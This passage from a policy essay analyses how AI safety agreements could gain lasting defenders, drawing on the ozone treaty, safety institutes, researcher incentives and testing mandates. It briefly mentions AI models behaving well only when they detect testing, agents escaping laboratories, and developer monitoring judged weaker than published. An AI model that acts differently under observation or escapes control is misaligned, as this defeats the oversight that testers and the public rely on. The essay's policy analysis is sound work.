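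A statute would stop a president from abolishing the institute on his own. He could still leave the top job empty, move the staff, or withhold reports unless the law required their publication. Obernolte has drafted a broader bill with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan that might do more. The institute would license independent organisations to audit advanced models, and leading developers would need a licensed auditor, though they would not have to follow the auditor's advice. The auditors would depend on the institute for their business and so have a reason to defend it. Most Democrats disliked the draft's broad override of state laws, which all but ended its chances of passing in 2026.

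### What does the international network offer its members?

The institutes also have an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI describes the change as a commitment to "rigorous, evidence-driven approaches". The new name also drops the word "safety", which the American administration had removed from its own institute's name a few months earlier.

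The network works mostly on methods for measuring AI systems. It has published a list of key practices and open questions, and members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work. This is useful because two laboratories that test the same model differently can reach different conclusions about whether it is dangerous.

But a government gives up very little by leaving. Suppose each of ten members spends $1 million developing a test and they publish all ten. A member that drops out saves its $1 million and can still download the other nine. It would lose something only if members shared their tests or results only with each other, and the most valuable private exchanges seem to happen under separate agreements. Britain and the United States have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, and the British government has others with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. The ozone treaty, by comparison,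 cut non-members off from trade in CFCs.

The United States has one reason to stay in the network, because its institute's duties include securing American "dominance" of international standards, which is easier as a member. This may help explain why NIST still announces the network's publications even though the administration withdrew from more than 60 other agreements and organisations in January 2026. But this reason does not depend on what the network does about safety. If members agreed on a standard that American developers disliked, the same reasoning could lead the United States to weaken the standard or leave. Unlike the national ozone offices, whose salaries came from an international fund, the institutes get no money from the network, so they would lose none if their country left.

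### Do AI researchers form an epistemic community?

Researchers outside government might defend a commitment even if no institute did. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share certain values and agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should follow. Such a group can have much more influence than its size would suggest when officials are unsure what is happening and need expert advice.

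In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) argues that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence on ozone, took it to governments and CFC makers, and helped both write their policies. He thinks their influence on the American government and DuPont mattered most, because it changed the situation facing every other government and company. He bases his account on official documents and more than 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN's environment programme is based.

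Participants interviewed soon after a success may exaggerate their own part in it, and DuPont also had commercial reasons to change its position. But its own scientists had warned it shortly before the change. Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole when governments signed the treaty, so an epistemic community can evidently be useful before it settles every question.

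Even so, the ozone scientists agreed with each other more than AI researchers do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers. On one question, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5 percent, but more than a third of respondents put it at 10 percent or higher. Researchers disagree partly about how fast AI will advance and partly about whether ordinary engineering will keep it under control. A government that wanted to leave an agreement could easily find respectable experts who thought it unnecessary.

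Government institutes and AI researchers also lack a common way to settle disagreements. Most ozone models included up to about 150 chemical and photochemical processes, and their results were very sensitive to assumptions. Raising the assumed growth in CFC emissions from 1.2 to 2.5 percent a year increased the projected harm to health by 90 percent. But scientists knew what to calculate, and in 1987 the UN called a meeting to compare different models' results for the same control plans. Instruments could later show whether the ozone was disappearing. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for misalignment, the tendency of an AI system to pursue aims its developers didn't intend. Behavioural tests can mislead because a system may behave well when it detects that it is being tested.

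There is more agreement on policy, at least among those who are worried. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. The letter, published by ARI (2026), cites that summer's incidents involving AI agents and several whistleblowers' accounts. Its signatories range from Public Citizen on the left to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, a politically broader group than the governors who defended the Paris Agreement.

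Most of them are campaign groups, though, and few are research organisations. Three of the individuals are well known for work on AI risk: Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Alexander Turner. The individuals also include Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had just lost his race for Congress. No leading developer is on the list. This looks more like an ordinary political coalition that includes some experts than like Haas's community, whose members worked inside governments and at DuPont. The difference matters because a senator who gets a letter from campaigners can find another from their opponents, but may hesitate to contradict a whole profession.

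No AI agreement created these supporters either, since most held their views before there was any commitment to defend.

### Researchers who need access and a salary

Researchers can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer gives them access, and the developer can decide what they see. Ozone scientists, by contrast, could measure the atmosphere without DuPont's permission.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published a review in October 2026 of part of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's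 methods would detect an increase in risk.

The review is good evidence that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on for access. But METR could be blunt partly because Anthropic had agreed to the review, and a developer that expected a worse one might not agree. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check those examples, so METR has to rely on its reputation to be believed, whereas the ozone scientists could point to published data.

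Government testers have the same difficulty. Their agreements with developers are voluntary, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed without explanation its web page about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. UK AISI has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications. It advertises that its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford University, and Leung used to lead OpenAI's governance team. People with that experience are hard to find elsewhere and are better able to spot problems, but hiring them also exposes an institute to suspicion. Campaigners may think its staff are too close to their old colleagues, while Burns lost his job partly because the White House disliked his former employer.

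Many safety researchers work for AI developers, and some left in the autumn of 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

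A researcher who leaves an AI developer is free to speak, and the public learns something from the departure that the company's safety report may not disclose. In Dai's terms, the departure informs people who would punish a broken promise if they knew about it. Leaving also removes a financial conflict of interest, since an employee who owns shares in the developer loses money if an agreement slows the company down, whatever she thinks about the risk.

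Worried employees also have strong reasons to stay. If they leave, companies will probably keep training models with fewer people inside to object. Somebody also has to run the tests and write the risk reports that METR and others review. At DuPont, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland could take their ozone calculations directly to the managers who decided the company's position, which no outside critic could do. But a safety researcher who wants an AI company to stop training will probably find its managers harder to persuade, because the company has no substitute to sell.

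Researchers who stay at AI companies can still speak publicly about the risks. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction from AI within a decade at above 10 percent. He also judged current models to be low-risk, as Anthropic did. He may well have been right, since METR's best guess was the same, but outsiders can't easily tell how much an employer influences an employee's judgement.

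Those who leave need other jobs, and governments could hire more of the people who take the advice of Bengio, who sits on the British institute's advisory board. But the American institute's $10 million from Congress would pay for only 25 researchers for a year, at an illustrative $400,000 each for salary and computing. Unlike the owner of a CFC-substitute plant, a good tester could take her skills elsewhere if governments abandoned testing, probably to a developer for higher pay. So she may believe in a safety commitment but have little to lose from its repeal.

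### Who would miss the US–China dialogue?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group of House members, had urged Trump to seek closer coordination with China on testing and incident reporting. One of its two leaders is Brian Fitzpatrick, the Pennsylvania Republican who voted against the bill that cut the clean-energy credits.

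When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) points out that neither government's written statement contained this.

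An earlier attempt shows how easily such talks can stop. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, but did not hold a second round before Biden left office. No company or agency lost enough to complain publicly.

The Chinese organisation that would lose the most if talks with Washington ended is probably the China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research institute under the industry ministry, and one of its purposes is to represent China in discussions with foreign AI institutes. Without the talks, its members would lose contacts and some standing with their own government. But they would still have domestic research to do, and they are not free to campaign against a decision by China's leaders and could at most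 advise against it in private.

The American institute would be the natural counterpart for any joint work on testing, but it would lose little if the dialogue ended, because its current duties treat China mainly as a competitor. These duties include assessing the abilities of "adversary" systems and looking for hidden weaknesses in them. It tested Kimi K3 with Britain and didn't need China's help. The administration may want such tests even more if relations worsen. American diplomats would lose a subject to negotiate, but they work for the president who would be ending the talks.

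The incident channel has better prospects than the dialogue if people come to rely on it. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange notices about missile tests and other military activity. The centres used to carry notices required by that year's treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and they have outlasted the treaty because both militaries want to know that a launch is only a test. A warning that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese or American laboratory could be just as valuable to the people who defend power grids and banks. They would have a reason to object if a president shut the channel down, but only once they had received useful information through it.

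## Which terms would create defenders of an AI agreement, and could they act in time?

Few of the companies, institutes and researchers that support AI safety commitments would lose much if a government dropped a commitment. Negotiators could change that through an agreement's terms, which affect who gains from it and how soon. Research on lasting policies offers some guidance, though much of it concerns American pensions and health insurance, which give people money.

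Early benefits help a policy survive. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, recount that American workers began paying the Social Security tax in 1937, but the original law delayed their pensions until 1942. A rival programme for poor old people paid out at once and became more popular. Congress brought the first pensions forward to 1940 and made them more generous, yet supporters still feared for Social Security in the mid-1940s. By contrast, Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, was running within a year of becoming law in 1965.

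People also have to notice the benefit. The Roosevelt Institute's *Can Policy Feedback Inoculate Clean Transitions?* (2023) cites Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson's argument that voters and interest groups need to both see and feel what a policy does for them. The Obama administration gave the middle class a large tax cut in 2009, but polls showed that few Americans knew about it by the next year's elections, according to Econofact's *Enacting Lasting Policies in an Era of Gridlock* (2021).

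Giving a lot to a few organised groups is better than giving a little to everybody. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen poor cities. To win votes, its sponsors extended it to 227 congressional districts without adding any money, so no city received enough to care about it, and the programme ended within a few years. Democracy Journal's *Beyond Deliverism* argues that changes in voters' feelings may also fade sooner than changes in organised groups. The American clean-energy law had this weakness, because many of the workers it would have employed had not yet moved near the factories.

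Investments that are hard to reverse give people more to lose, but they can also make a policy too expensive to keep. In 2007 Spain guaranteed high prices for solar power. The government expected 400 megawatts of solar capacity by 2010, but Spain had nearly 4,000 by 2011. About 55,000 families had put their savings into solar farms. By 2013 the government owed utilities nearly $35 billion, and it ended the guarantee even though nearly 30,000 of those families faced bankruptcy. The Roosevelt Institute credits the investors' anger with reducing a later tax on home solar power and helping the industry recover, though cheaper solar panels surely helped too.

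Finally, a policy's costs should not unite its opponents. *Limiting Policy Backlash* (Patashnik 2019) recommends dividing the interests of opposing groups and relying more on taxes that people hardly notice. Congress did the opposite in 1988, when it added drug coverage to Medicare and charged better-off pensioners up to $800 extra for it. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the maximum, and Congress repealed the law about a year later.

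AI safety starts at a disadvantage on most of these points, as does climate policy, which *Durable by Design?* (2020) describes as especially prone to reversal. The main benefit of AI safety is accidents that don't happen, which are hard to see, so an agreement would also have to give its defenders other benefits.

### Five terms that could create defenders

Access to foreign customers is probably the most valuable thing an agreement could offer. *From Particles to Policy* (2026), a paper on coordinating efforts to cool the planet with reflective particles, credits the ozone treaty's trade limits with giving countries a strong incentive to join. Members of an AI agreement could let their banks, hospitals and public offices buy advanced models only from developers in countries that belong to it or that enforce the same rules. A developer with many customers in other member countries would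 then lose them if its own government left and dropped the rules.

The exemption has to apply to countries, as it did in the ozone treaty. Exempting any company that passes the tests would be fairer, but a developer could keep its foreign customers after its government withdrew, so it would have little reason to oppose the withdrawal. The term would fail if the members bought too few models to matter. A large country outside the agreement might also retaliate. Open-weight models are harder to keep out, though regulators can still forbid hospitals to use them.

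Independent testing would create defenders more directly if the agreement required developers to pay for it. They could pay a public body, which would choose the evaluator, so that the evaluator could report unfavorable results without losing the client. A multi-year contract would let the evaluator hire and train people. The evaluator and its staff would then both have something to lose if testing stopped.

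An international fund could pay for national AI offices in smaller countries, as the Multilateral Fund did for ozone offices. The fund would do little in the United States or China, since neither is likely to let foreign donors pay the people who test its most sensitive technology. Congress could instead let the American institute keep fees it collects from developers, which would protect it from annual budget cuts but make it partly dependent on the industry it tests.

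National law should set the date when testing must begin, as the AIM Act set the cap on refrigerant supply. A law on AI could bar developers from releasing any model in a defined class without an independent test from 1 January 2029. The institute would choose the tests but could not postpone the date. A company deciding whether to build a testing business would then know that ending the requirement would take an act of Congress.

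A national law may also be easier to defend than a treaty. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, showing them pairs of hypothetical regulations and asking them to choose one from each. Respondents chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. But Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. An American politician could therefore probably win more support by defending safety tests than by defending treaty membership.

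The last term would give members early access to each other's reports of AI incidents. A bank or power company in a member country might learn within hours that an AI agent had escaped from a laboratory, and how, while non-members would wait 90 days for a public summary. The recipients are already organised, and they would start to benefit with the first useful warning. But secrecy could leave people elsewhere exposed to the same attack. Members would therefore have to warn everyone about urgent threats and keep only the technical details to themselves, which would make membership less valuable.

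### What would evaluators and developers have at stake?

Paid testing would not be enough by itself, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose ten developers with combined revenue of $200 billion must each have four models tested a year. For each test, the developer pays $2.5 million in fees and spends another $2.5 million on its own staff to prepare. The 40 tests would cost developers $200 million a year. Evaluators would receive $100 million of that and, if they kept 15 percent as profit, would earn $15 million.

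| | Evaluators | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $100 million | $200 billion |
| What 1 percent of revenue would buy in lobbying | $1 million | $2 billion |
| Yearly gain or loss from the testing requirement | $15 million gain | $200 million loss |

What each side stands to gain or lose is a better guide to a rule's survival than what each could spend. Developers could outspend evaluators by 2,000 to one, but they wouldn't spend $2 billion to avoid a cost of $200 million. In the Norland example, when each side pooled its money, a rule's chance of survival was its defenders' stake divided by the two sides' combined stakes. Here evaluators have $15 million at stake and developers have $200 million, so the rule's chance is 15/215, or about 7 percent.

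Doubling the fees would raise evaluators' profit to $30 million and developers' costs to $300 million, but the chance of survival would barely improve, to 9 percent. Delays could easily hurt more than the higher fees would help. If each test delayed a release by a week and cost the developer $5 million in profit, developers' total costs would double to $400 million and the chance of survival would fall below 4 percent. If evaluators could start work before a model was finished, they would earn the same income and provoke much less opposition.

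Market access could turn some developers into defenders. Suppose four of them sell heavily to other member countries and would together lose $150 million a year in profit if their own country dropped the requirement. Testing costs them $80 million, so they gain $70 million on balance and join the defenders. The defenders' stake is now $85 million, against $120 million for the other six developers, which gives the requirement a 41 percent chance of surviving. If the four had stayed neutral, the chance would have been 11 percent.

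The example leaves out voters, courts and the difficulty of repealing a statute, all of which could help the defenders. It also assumes that companies consider only money. But it suggests that negotiators should focus more on giving some developers a reason to change sides than on making evaluators rich.

### Could the defenders form in time?

Creating defenders takes time. DuPont thought it would need about five years to mass-produce CFC substitutes, and by the time Congress considered repealing the ozone rules in 1995, companies had been investing for eight years. Congress cut the clean-energy law less than three years after passing it. The technology covered by an AI agreement might change completely in even less time.

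Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the AI Futures Project in November, expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The two forecasts concern different milestones:

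| | AI Futures Project | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Date of forecast | November 2026 | April and May 2026 |
| Milestone | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | AI outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost |
| Expected date | 2027 | 2050 (median expert) or 2047 (median superforecaster) |
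| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | AI reaches the milestone before 2100, which both groups thought 80 percent likely |

Automating AI research is a narrower task than automating every office job, but this difference in definitions doesn't explain most of the gap. AI Futures also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The median expert on the panel gave a 25 percent chance of the broader milestone by 2039 if it happens this century, or roughly 20 percent overall.

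The AI Futures forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had put the chance of a speed-up this large below 4 percent. AI Futures admits that it published quickly and doesn't yet know where the model went wrong. Most of its simpler calculations give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

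The panel answered six months before METR's estimate, and one of its forecasts already looked too slow. The median expert thought that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos could handle tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. We can't tell from one benchmark when AI will replace lawyers or accountants, but negotiators would be unwise to plan on having until 2050.

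If the AI Futures forecast is right, no new industry will emerge in time to defend an agreement. The agreement would have to rely on existing groups, such as banks, insurers, power companies and the few evaluators now in business. Incident sharing could begin within months because it needs little new equipment. Governments could also start by making testing a condition of their own purchases, which often requires no new law. Factories, specialised chips and most international funding for national offices would come too late.

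An agreement that slowed AI development would give defenders more time to form. Lifland and colleagues favour an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. But a pause is the hardest commitment to defend in its first year, since the largest developers bear immediate costs and hardly anyone earns money from it. Governments would have to keep it in force themselves at first, by monitoring each other and threatening to respond to cheating. A developer that believed it was months from automating its own research would also have far more to gain from ending the pause than $200 million a year.

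If the panel is right, a testing industry has time to grow, and most policies last long enough for that. Patashnik and Zelizer cite research finding that an American spending programme has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so about 90 percent last the decade. An AI agreement would be less secure, since a president acting alone can withdraw from most international agreements. A long wait would also give the industry time to become attached to its methods.

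### How could members replace an outdated test?

Evaluators may want to keep an old test after the greater danger has shifted, for example from chatbots that explain how to make a weapon to AI agents that can break into computer systems. Developers that have learned to pass the old test would also prefer to keep it. The two groups, which once disagreed about whether to require testing, might then agree to leave the test unchanged. This would weaken the requirement without repealing it, because an unchanged test becomes less useful as models change.

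The agreement should therefore make the duty to test hard to remove but the test itself easy to replace. The Montreal Protocol does something similar for chemicals. Adding a new family of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list with an "adjustment", which needs no new ratification. If members can't agree unanimously on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries voting. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the clause that makes these decisions "binding on all Parties", normally six months after the United Nations circulates them.

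Adjustments can take effect much faster than amendments. Members agreed a set of adjustments in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and most took effect for every member eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment almost six years after it was adopted.

Members also scheduled their reviews in advance. An early set of adjustments, reprinted in a compendium from the Marine Mammal Commission, committed them to review the CFC timetable in 1992 with the aim of accelerating it. They did so in Copenhagen that November and moved the developed countries' phase-out from 2000 to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* confirms that these changes, too, bound every member. Companies that had invested in substitutes could gain from a faster timetable, and this procedure gave the treaty's defenders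 a way to ask for one.

An adjustment doesn't automatically change what a factory must do. The American government could move its CFC deadline quickly because Congress had given it that power in 1990. In 2006 a federal appeals court declined to enforce a later decision by the protocol's members about methyl bromide exemptions, partly because Congress had not made such decisions part of American law. The members' decision was not an adjustment, but the case shows why a national AI law should specify in advance which international changes regulators must adopt.

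Part of the procedure could carry over to AI. The treaty could require independent testing for named dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and list the approved tests in an annex that members could change by vote. A new kind of duty, such as a limit on training, would still need ratification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would also leave many details out of the main text. It compares this with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles the details of inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

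Voting on AI tests would be harder than voting on CFCs. Ozone negotiators were mostly changing dates and percentages for chemicals they could measure in tonnes. Two AI tests may measure different things, so members could disagree about which is stricter or suspect each other of favouring their own developers. The United States and China would also probably refuse to let other countries outvote them, and if each had a veto, either could keep an outdated test in place.

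To get around a veto, members could make every test expire after a year unless they renew it. If they can't agree on a replacement, the duty to test would remain, and each national institute would choose its own method until they do. Some institutes might choose an easy method, but no country could preserve the old test by refusing to vote. Members would also need to act faster than countries did on ozone, since a developer can release several models in eight months. They could let a technical committee add an emergency test within 30 days, subject to a later vote.

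Evaluators' contracts should make these changes easy to accept. The public body could pay for a set number of testing hours and for retraining, rather than for a particular test. An evaluator would then lose little if members replaced the test, but would still lose its income if they abolished testing.
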